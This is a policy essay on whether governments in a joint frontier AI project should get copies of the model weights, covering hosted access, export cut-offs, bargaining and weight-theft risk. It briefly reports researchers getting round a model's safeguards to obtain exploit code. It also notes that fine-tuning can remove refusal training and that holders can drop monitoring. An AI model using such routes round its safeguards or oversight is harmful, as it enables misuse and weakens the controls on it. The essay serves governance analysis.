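# Should Member States Get Copies of a Jointly Developed Frontier AI Model's Weights?

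## What would a government hold if it held a copy of the weights?

In a joint AI project, several governments own or direct a laboratory or programme that trains a shared AI model. Governments have begun to plan such projects because a frontier model, one at or near the current limit of what AI can do, costs more than most countries can pay alone. Once the model is trained, the members must decide where to keep it and who may run it. Some may be content to use it over a network, while others may ask for a copy of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, to keep on their own machines.

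A member state with a copy of the weights can keep using the model even if its partners cut it off. Those partners can no longer see what it does with the model, and thieves have one more place to steal the weights from. How much this matters depends on what the weights are and what it takes to use them.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through dozens of layers, where it multiplies and adds them with other numbers that stay fixed. These fixed numbers are the weights, also called parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Running the model this way is called inference. A chatbot's answer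 takes a few hundred rounds. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser, may need millions.

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them automatically. A computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts every weight accordingly and repeats the process with new passages, through trillions of tokens. Later training on example answers and tasks with checkable results turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

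As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and inference takes about two. (Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and the rule then applies to that fraction.) So training a model on 30 trillion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as producing 90 trillion tokens with it afterwards. A government that receives the finished weights does not have to repeat the training or the failed experiments that came before it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that training is a large, concentrated cost that doesn't depend on how many users a country has, while each country's inference costs grow with use. This is the case for pooling the training, but a member with its own copy still has to pay for inference.

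Fine-tuning means training a working model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A ministry could fine-tune a model on its own case files, or on a national language that made up little of the original training data. This produces a new set of weights, which in practice belongs to whoever did the fine-tuning, whatever the contract says about ownership.

### A trillion parameters, worked through

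If a model has a trillion parameters and each is stored as a single byte, its weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. A connection of ten gigabits per second, a speed that universities and large offices commonly buy, would transfer the file in a little over 13 minutes, though real transfers run somewhat slower.

The size is realistic, since Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Leading American companies do not publish their figures, and their largest models may well be bigger, but transfer time grows in proportion to size. Five trillion parameters at a byte each would take a little over an hour on the same line. Developers often keep weights at a higher precision of two bytes each, which doubles the file, and they can compress them to half a byte with some loss of quality.

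To run the model, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory of its AI chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128. The trillion-parameter file fits, leaving about 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results of conversations in progress. One such server is enough for a small team to question the model, test it or use it for a secret project.

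A whole government needs far more, and how much more depends on how its officials use the model. If half a million officials each have it write 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 English words) over an eight-hour day, it must produce about 174,000 tokens a second. At 10,000 tokens a second per server, that takes 18 servers, or 144 chips. That rate is optimistic for a machine as full as the one above, but reachable when many servers divide the work between them. If the officials instead hand their work to agents and each official uses a million tokens a day, the government needs about 1,740 servers and nearly 14,000 chips, before any allowance for busy hours, breakdowns or the text that the model has to read. Abecassis and colleagues count 24,000 chips in Jupiter, the German public supercomputer.

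These workloads are assumed and too uncertain to budget from, but they show why two members with identical files could be in very different positions. A large member with its own data centres could use its copy across the whole government. A small one might have enough computing power for its intelligence service and a research institute, and would rely on somebody else's machines for everything else. Both would need a supply of chips, which Abecassis and colleagues note means American chips in practice.

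Altering the model takes more hardware than running it. Retraining every weight in the usual way takes around sixteen bytes of memory per weight, because the computer keeps several running records for each one. A model with a trillion parameters would need sixteen terabytes, or fifteen of the eight-chip servers. Less demanding methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, often with well under one per cent as many parameters, so a handful of servers is enough.

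### What the holder can do, and what its partners cannot undo

Copying the weights takes some minutes of network time and a disk. The copy works as well as the original, which stays where it was. A project that has spent billions of euros on a model can therefore supply twenty members for almost the same price as one, and a member that decides to pass the file on can do so just as cheaply.

A government that holds the weights can also alter the model. Some restraints are in the weights themselves, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with weapons, and further training can weaken or remove that habit. Other restraints are part of the service through which a company offers the model, so they don't come with the weights. The company can screen requests and answers with separate software, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A member state that runs the weights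 on its own servers can rebuild these protections or leave them out.

Finally, the project cannot recall a copy. A member can delete the file in front of inspectors, but they cannot tell from this whether it has kept a duplicate on another disk. The file also keeps working after the agreement lapses. The partners' one remaining source of leverage is that they can withhold the next model. A member that falls out with the project would have only the model it was given and any improvements it could make itself. Abecassis and colleagues expect the frontier to keep moving, so they want a permanent research programme with many small experiments and a few very large training runs. Under such a programme, a single copy would lose value every year, but a model that could help to build a dangerous weapon when it was released could still do so after better models exist.

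### Owning a model, keeping it and using it

"Having" a model can mean several things, including owning it, storing its weights and using it, and a joint project can grant these separately, as AI companies already do. Anthropic owns its Claude models. Amazon runs them in its own data centres for its cloud customers, so it is responsible for part of the models' physical security. Those customers use the models without owning them or storing the weights.

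Ownership determines who may legally license the model, sell it, collect the income or sue over its misuse. Seven governments can own a model in equal shares while its weights are stored in one building in one of the seven countries. Custody is physical and technical control of the stored weights, including the building, the disks, the staff who can log in and any encryption keys. Custody can be split among members. If one member stores an encrypted file of the weights and the others keep the key, the first cannot run the model on its own.

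The right to use the model is also separate from holding the weights. Under hosted access, a member sends requests to a service and gets answers back. The terms can be generous, with guaranteed capacity and even fine-tuning done by the service for the member. But access lasts only as long as the operator keeps the service running, as the June 2026 loss of access to US models showed.

A full copy, meaning usable, unencrypted weights under one member's sole control, is the strongest of these positions. It gives the member custody and, in practice, unlimited use, but not ownership. A contract may forbid military use or transfer to outsiders, and it legally binds the member, but the other members have no technical means of stopping a breach. A full copy also lacks much of what an independent programme needs, including the training data, the training code and know-how, and the engineers. A member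 could build a successor with these, whereas the weights alone only let it run and adapt the present model.

### The joint projects that exist

The closest thing to a full joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it together with the European Commission. It is due to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. Over the same period, the participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work), equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and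 night. Operations are due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The sums are modest for frontier AI development. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, counting hardware and electricity but not salaries, though they urged caution about the figures. EFAI may not be trying to compete at the frontier anyway. The Élysée presents EFAI's plans under the words "Beyond Large Language Models" and describes research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The laboratory could take years to produce a model whose weights its members would argue over.

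The word "open" is the launch text's best clue to who would receive such a model. The Élysée calls EFAI an open, non-profit laboratory and speaks of open science. If that comes to mean publishing the weights, members would not need to be given copies, since anyone could download them. But many laboratories that call themselves open have published their papers and smaller models while keeping their strongest model back. The initiative is to take the form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that EU member states set up to run a digital project together. Its statutes would be a natural place to settle who gets the weights before a dispute arises.

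Other schemes share computers, and whoever trains a model on them keeps it. The European Union has opened Jupiter and its other publicly funded supercomputers to Canadian researchers and start-ups, as Loupia reported in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026). In July 2026, backed by eighteen member states, it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for which it hoped to raise more than €30 billion, according to Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d'euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026). Such centres could one day train or serve a common model, but they do not yet have one whose weights could be shared among member states.

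The fullest plan for a common frontier model is still the Blueprint (Abecassis et al., November 2025), a memo by 29 authors whose lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It addresses "bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The Blueprint proposes that these countries train models together in a few core facilities, and it promises members "guaranteed, cheap access" to the results. It leaves the form of access to the founders, who could license the models, have a central body run them for all members, release them openly, or combine these options. For illustration, the memo assumes licensing, perhaps with rights in proportion to each member's contribution of money, chips, data or people.

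A licence may cover either a file on the member's own servers or an account with a service, and these are opposites in terms of who controls the model. Other parts of the plan favour giving members the file. Abecassis and colleagues want companies in the member countries to specialise in post-training, the later rounds that shape a model for particular uses, and they suggest that inference and specialised fine-tuning could run independently at separate sites. A central service could offer much of this, but having the weights makes it easier. They also note that the most advanced closed models have reportedly passed national-security thresholds that call for strong protection of their weights, which is a reason to keep the number of sites small. They do not try to resolve this tension, which is understandable because they were writing for governments that had not yet agreed to build anything.

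No joint project has yet distributed a frontier model to its members. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues knew of no direct precedent even for jointly building one, and EFAI has not yet opened. Claims about what governments would do with their copies, or what they would do to one another if they had no copies, are therefore mostly predictions. They are based on AI companies' experience with their own weights and on older technologies that states built together or shared.

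## Why would a member government insist on its own copy?

The best-supported prediction is that a state may cut off foreigners' access to a model that runs on its territory. The US government did so in June 2026. Those who lost access were a company's customers, not members of a joint project, but any government now negotiating over a shared model will have the episode in mind.

### The June 2026 cut-off

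Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that Glasswing had opened a week earlier to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

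The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

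The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation aimed at military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Applying these powers to the use of a model over the internet was new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress the order had not gone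 through interagency review and had not needed to.

These legal doubts don't help a government that wants a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompt hardly counts as releasing the model's technology, but accepts that giving access to the weights probably does. A host state with similar laws would therefore have a stronger legal basis for blocking delivery of a copy than for blocking use of a service. A member would need to have the weights on its own territory before any dispute began.

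Allied governments reacted within two days. On Sunday 14 June, the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, came closest to calling for a joint project. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

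The G7 leaders met in Évian from 15 to 17 June and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reported that he also called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

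The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos licence, and Anthropic restored that model to a group of US organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable was available worldwide again. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. The European Commission was still negotiating for access on 1 July, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

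Members of a joint project would have a treaty and some say in how the project is run, whereas Anthropic's foreign users had only a customer's contract. But the US government does not seem to have been targeting its allies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and used the strongest measure available at short notice, without seriously considering the effect abroad (Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*). If so, a treaty promise not to use the model against partners would not have prevented the order, because officials who believe a model is dangerous may shut it down before checking what the treaty allows.

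A member with its own copy would have kept working through those 18 days. It would also have lacked the new filter until it built its own, which would matter a great deal if the danger were real.

### Chips and ageing

A copy is little use without computing power, and few governments have the thousands of spare chips needed to use AI agents heavily. Nolan cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's capacity at about a tenth of America's. Renting computing power in an emergency would be expensive. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays xAI, a rival developer, $1.25 billion a month to use one cluster.

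The government that cuts off a model may also be able to cut off chips. On 19 November 2026, a new US rule extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such a rule delays new deliveries but doesn't switch off chips that are already installed. The protection a copy gives therefore depends on the hardware the member has at the cut-off.

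The other reply is that the copy soon falls behind newer models. Leicht guesses that having a frontier system "helps for about three months". The releases of mid-2026 make this plausible. OpenAI began a staggered release of GPT-5.6 in the same month that Fable 5 came out. Anthropic also repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. The test was easy, and passing it doesn't make those models equal to Fable. But the results show that a government can be alarmed by a capability in the newest model that older models already have.

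Leicht's three months describe how long a model keeps its lead, but it can remain useful after losing it. An overtaken model still translates documents and summarises case files as well as it did on its first day, so a copy could serve for years in this kind of work. In cyberdefence, the use that made Mythos so sought after, a copy would lose value much faster, because attackers would be using newer models to look for flaws that the old one misses.

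### What the insurance is worth

A rough calculation shows how these points combine. Suppose the hosted service is worth €1 billion a year to a member, and there is a 5% chance each year that the host cuts it off. After a cut-off, the copy replaces 60% of the lost value in the first year, 30% in the second and nothing after that, which comes to €900 million in total. Because the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year, the copy is worth 5% of that, or €45 million a year. This is 4.5% of the value of the service.

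This assumes that the copy is new when the cut-off comes. If the project hands over one version and never updates it, the member's model will already be a year old if the cut-off comes in the second year. It then provides 30% for one more year, so the cover falls to 0.15 (5% of 3). By the third year the copy is worth nothing as insurance. If the member receives every update, the copy is always new and the cover stays at 0.45.

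| Year after delivery | Value of one copy, never updated | Value of a copy with every update |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.35 |

So a member that wants insurance should care more about the right to updates than about the first file. If updates continued after the cut-off, the copy would replace almost the whole service, and its value would rise towards 1.0 a year (two years at 10, times 5%). But a host that stops the service will presumably stop the updates too, so the newer weights would have to come from another member willing to pass them on.

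All these figures are assumptions, and changing them can matter more than adding updates:

- **A short cut-off.** The June 2026 order lasted 18 days. Over 18 days the service is worth about 0.49, so even a copy that replaced it perfectly would be worth only about 0.025 a year at the same 5% risk. The case for a copy as insurance depends on cut-offs that last much longer than the one that has happened.
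- **Another supplier.** If the member could switch to an openly available model worth 5 a year, the copy would add only 1 in the first year and nothing in the second. Its value falls to 0.05.
- **Idle machines.** If the member has to keep servers in reserve at a cost of 1 a year, the yearly chance of a cut-off must exceed 11% before the copy pays for itself.
- **A crisis.** A host is perhaps most likely to cut off a member during a serious dispute, when the member needs the model most. If the service is worth 30 a year at such a time, the copy's value triples to 1.35.

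The sum also counts only the member's own benefit. A copy has downsides for the other members too, such as a greater risk of theft.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

A member can lose out even if it keeps its access to the model. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party has put money it can't recover into a venture that another party controls, and the controlling party then demands better terms. A lawyer negotiating for a member would cite Iran, which bought a stake in the French-based uranium enrichment company Eurodif and never received any enriched uranium from it.

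Suppose a member has paid its share of the training, and the service is worth €300 million a year to it. The host then asks for an extra €200 million a year, or for support worth as much in a trade dispute. The member can't recover its earlier payment whatever it decides. It agrees, because refusing would lose it €300 million a year, while agreeing still leaves it €100 million a year ahead.

With a new copy that keeps 60% of the value, the member could refuse the host's demands and still have €180 million, so the host could extract at most €120 million that year. The copy protects the member even if it is never used, because the host knows the member has it. But this protection weakens as the copy ages. After a year without updates, the copy keeps only 30% of the value and the host could demand up to €210 million, so a patient host would stop the updates and wait.

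Members can also protect themselves without a copy. If they pay for each training run separately, they can withhold the next payment. Some also supply things the project cannot easily replace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the chipmaking machines, materials and memory that Europe, Japan and South Korea sell to the American technology industry, and argues that this mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. In a joint project, partners that exploited a member with such goods would risk losing access to them. A member that contributed only money would have the strongest reason to demand a copy, but would also be likely to have the fewest chips to run it on.

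The same report describes European governments competing over where to put their computing centres. It treats this as a dispute about jobs and national champions. The hold-up problem gives each government another reason to want the site, because the host is the only member that nobody can hold up this way.

### Keeping one state from taking everything

Some people expect AI to become so powerful that whoever controls the leading system could dominate everyone else. On that view, a copy helps protect a government from being dominated, which would be much worse than losing a year or two of service.

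*AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain overwhelming power. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The project must decide what rules the system follows, and by default its governing board has the last word. If the system then helps to build much better successors very quickly, the project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might hand power back, for example by giving the weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to. The note describes parts of this account as speculative and its own recommendations as weakly held.

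Forethought proposes sharing control among several democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The note doesn't propose giving each of them a copy, but a member might want one because votes on a board count only while the host respects them. If the host sent soldiers into the data centre, the other members would lose their say over the model but keep any copies they held at home. Forethought also suggests that governments outside a leading national project might obtain its weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Agreeing on copies in advance would be a safer way to reach a similar result.

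A member with the same weights as the host would still have less power if it had fewer chips. If the host has 100,000 chips and a member has 5,000, the host can run twenty times as many AI researchers to develop the next model. If AI progress speeds up further progress, as in Forethought's scenario, the gap then grows and the member's copy becomes outdated. The member would also have to retrain its copy before trusting it if the project had trained the model to defer to the governing board and the host had taken control of the board.

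If AI progress is slow, a copy stays useful for longer, but no single state is then likely to capture most of the benefits. Copies would do most to preserve a balance of power if progress were neither slow nor fast, so that a dangerous lead could emerge but would take years to build, and if members had substantial computing power of their own. Those conditions are possible, but they support a much narrower claim than that copies prevent domination.

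### Work that cannot leave the building

Intelligence services and defence ministries have reason to want their own copy of the weights because they will not send classified material to machines controlled by another state, even a friendly state. Their questions to the model could alone reveal what a government knows, which systems it is worried about and whom it is watching.

Good safety practice on a hosted service makes this worse. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it can study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. A joint project that took misuse seriously would probably want something similar. The host could then read a member's secrets in the same logs that the project used to catch that member's rogue employees.

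The replies about chips and ageing are weaker for secret work, because a secret project needs little hardware and many of its tasks don't need the newest model. The copy is also useful when there is no quarrel and nothing else goes wrong. If a tenth of the model's potential value to the member comes from work the member would never put on a shared service, a copy that ages at the rate assumed above provides 0.6 in its first year, compared with the 0.45 it is worth as insurance.

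Armed forces have made similar demands about other equipment. Britain, for instance, pressed the United States for access to the F-35 fighter's source code so that it could maintain and modify its own aircraft. For AI, however, the ministry needs a machine on its own premises that nobody outside can read, and it may not need a full copy of the weights as well. A sealed system that runs the model without revealing the weights could meet most of the need, if the ministry trusted the seal. It is harder to let a government change the model in secret. An intelligence service that fine-tunes the model on agents' reports would need a way to do so without showing the project the reports or the altered weights.

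### Getting governments to join, and to stay

Supporters of a joint project also have reason to offer copies, because governments might not pay without them. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for some three million chips and the data centres to house them. He admits the figures are rough, but they are far beyond what any one middle-sized country would spend. A finance minister would find it easier to defend even a small share of that in parliament if the country were getting its own copy of the model rather than an account to use it.

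A copy might also draw on the same money as national projects. Japan's Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and industry and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. South Korea is supporting several groups of companies that build Korean models. Brookings recommends that such countries share the largest training runs while each keeps control of its own applications, languages and specialised uses. A country with the weights could largely decide for itself how to develop these.

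But a copy of the weights doesn't provide the engineers and know-how that a national project builds up. A government that wants those will keep its own programme anyway and may use the copy to improve it. Nobody has tested how much more a government would contribute if it were promised a copy. Promising one to every contributor would be unnecessary. Leicht suggests that countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access on slightly worse terms and without full voting rights. Copies could likewise be limited to the core group.

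Leicht worries more that members will leave. The United States would have good reason to tempt them away one at a time, and he doubts that Britain would refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and computing sites at the start. Governments would also own shares in the project, with limits on early withdrawal, so that those who left would lose what they had put in. He doesn't discuss giving members copies, and he doubts that governments would pay for such a project at all.

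Copies would undercut this remedy, because a member that left would forfeit its money and shares but keep the weights. It could even offer them to the government that had tempted it to leave. It would lose access to updates, though, which on the figures above account for most of a copy's value after the first year. A project worried about defection would therefore secure binding commitments before handing over the weights, and supply new versions only to members that stayed.

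A cautious member would want the opposite order. Once it has irrevocably committed its money, it can no longer withhold an instalment if the host changes the terms, so Leicht's remedy would leave it more exposed to hold-up than before. That member could reasonably ask for the copy, or something else the host cannot switch off, when it signs.

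## How much does each further copy raise the risk of theft?

A copy insures the member that holds it, but all members bear the risk that somebody steals it. A thief who breaks into any site that stores the weights gets the whole model, however secure the other sites are.

### One success is enough

Suppose that every site has the same chance, p, of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, and that what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. One site gets through the year with probability 1 − p, and n sites all get through it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

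1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for a site that holds frontier weights, so these figures are only illustrative. If p is 2% a year, a project with one site that gives copies to eight members raises its annual risk from 2% to about 17%, because it then has nine sites. If one of the nine is careless and has a 20% risk, about the same as eleven ordinary sites combined, the total rises to about 32%.

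The risk also builds up over time. Over five years, one site has about a 10% chance of a theft, and nine ordinary sites have about a 60% chance. Old weights are worth less to a thief, but if the project sends out updates, every site will keep holding weights worth stealing. Each of the nine sites would have to cut its own annual risk to about 0.2%, a ninth of the single site's risk, to bring their combined risk down to 2% a year.

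A further copy raises the risk of theft most when the existing copies are well guarded. If the existing sites have a combined risk R and the new site has a risk q, the new site adds q × (1 − R). For example, a member's site with a 10% risk would raise a project's total risk from 2% to nearly 12%, about six times as high. If the project's risk were already 60%, the same site would add only four percentage points.

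Further copies still do some harm when the weights are already badly guarded, because they make later thefts more likely, which the formula ignores because it counts only the first. An intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, while a criminal who stole them a year later might sell them to anyone.

### Shared software and weak sites

The risks at real sites are not independent. Nine sites that run the same model will probably use the same chips, operating system and serving software, so a single flaw could expose all of them. For a given p, this lowers the chance of at least one theft, because failures tend to happen together. If half of each site's 2% comes from a flaw that all nine share, the total falls from 17% to about 10%. If the whole 2% came from such a flaw, nine sites would be no more likely to suffer a theft than one.

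However, sites do not repair a shared flaw at the same time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries two months after Microsoft had published a repair. It also describes a breach at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw whose repair had been available for more than two years. A project is exposed to a known flaw until its slowest member installs the update, which could take a long time with nine national administrations.

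Attackers also choose their targets, and one with the resources for only a single serious operation would attack the least secure of the nine sites. In that case, the other eight add nothing to the risk of theft.

| Chance of at least one theft in a year | Nine sites at 2% | Eight sites at 2%, one at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sites fail independently | 17% | 32% |
| Half of an ordinary site's risk comes from a flaw that all nine share | 10% | 26% |
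| One attacker tries only the weakest site | 2% | 20% |

The number of copies greatly affects the risk of theft in the first row and has no effect in the last. The careless site accounts for more than half of the total in every row. If theft were the only concern, a project choosing between three additional careful members and one careless member should admit the three careful ones.

Each new site also adds people with access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people at a developer should have authorised access, and some insisted on the low tens. If each site needed 30, nine sites would need 270, and each government would vet its own people. Authorised people can do more damage than burglars, as Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan did in nuclear programmes. Each site would also have its own equipment suppliers and maintenance contractors.

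Each further copy also adds deliveries. Updates provide most of a copy's value after the first year, and every update means sending the full weights to every holder again. Four updates a year for eight members makes 32 deliveries a year. Regular deliveries weaken one of the better defences, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. A limit of one megabit a second would stretch the 13-minute transfer of a one-terabyte file to about three months, long enough for somebody to notice. A project that regularly ships its weights has to exempt those deliveries from the limit and prevent thieves from using the exemption.

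### RAND's five levels

Most people now discuss these defences using the scale from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls and software updates |
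| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted, in a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, eight independent layers |

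The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends on how badly a state wants the weights. RAND has in mind institutions that can carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but can mount the top-priority attacks that SL5 is meant to withstand against only a handful of targets. A frontier model owned by several governments could well be one of those targets.

SL5 would also change how people work. When the weights are not in production use, they stay on a network with no outside connection. Guards supervise everyone who enters, and the site needs protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence. When something breaks, staff may have to leave the service down instead of connecting a device to repair it. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

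RAND warned that the levels are a guide and not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But the report is clear that even if security is otherwise comprehensive, thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy elsewhere, and that money spent on one weakness does not make up for another.

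### Where laboratories and governments stand

The leading companies have improved their security since 2024 but remain well short of the highest level. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met SL3. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly that level. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI laboratories, gave a personal estimate in the talk *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few had started on SL4. Thiergart also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. These are outsiders' judgements, since companies do not publish scores.

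Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it protects the weights of its stronger models against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target it, or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Every engineer who ran a member's copy would fit that definition.

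A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company's next report, in August, said no frontier developer could yet keep out the most capable state attackers. The company expected this to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies. A joint project that placed copies with its members would also add sites whose security varies.

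The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, is trying to make the top security level, SL5, possible by 2028 or 2029. In the group's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. According to the online essay *Implications of the AI security gap*, companies are at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5, and such security would slow research a lot.

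The draft allows a secure network to extend over several locations, but each must meet every requirement. The systems that handle the weights form a "weight enclave", which must stay within one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several layers of encryption could protect a long-distance connection against a state. A member that wanted a copy would therefore have to build a second facility to the same standard as the first. A small member could not save much by building a smaller facility, because the walls, guards and vetting cost much the same for one server as for a hundred.

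Government facilities are harder to place on RAND's scale because governments keep the details of their security secret. A data centre approved for Top Secret work should have better vetting and physical protection than a typical company site. But Top Secret protection is only one item on RAND's SL5 list, so approval for classified work does not show that a site has reached SL5. Governments have also lost very sensitive files. WannaCry, for instance, used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

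### What thieves have taken so far

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one definite leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and a second arguable one. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which somebody posted online in March 2023 while Meta was distributing it to approved researchers. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

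In both cases the developer had given the model to outsiders, and the leak came from the recipients' side. This is the most direct evidence about what happens when weights go to trusted recipients, and it is not encouraging, but it is limited. Meta was sending LLaMA to researchers at many institutions and treated it as a research tool. A government that received a strategic asset under a treaty would guard it far more closely. The two cases show how a distributed model can leak, but they are not enough to estimate p.

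Laboratories have lost information more often than weights:

- **OpenAI, 2023.** A hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private details of its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- **Anthropic, March 2026.** Leaked documents described the unreleased Mythos model as the company's most capable yet, as Curry (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*, reported.
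- **Anthropic, April 2026.** The company learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, which stayed within their reach for about two weeks. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap within a day, but only after an outsider had tipped it off.

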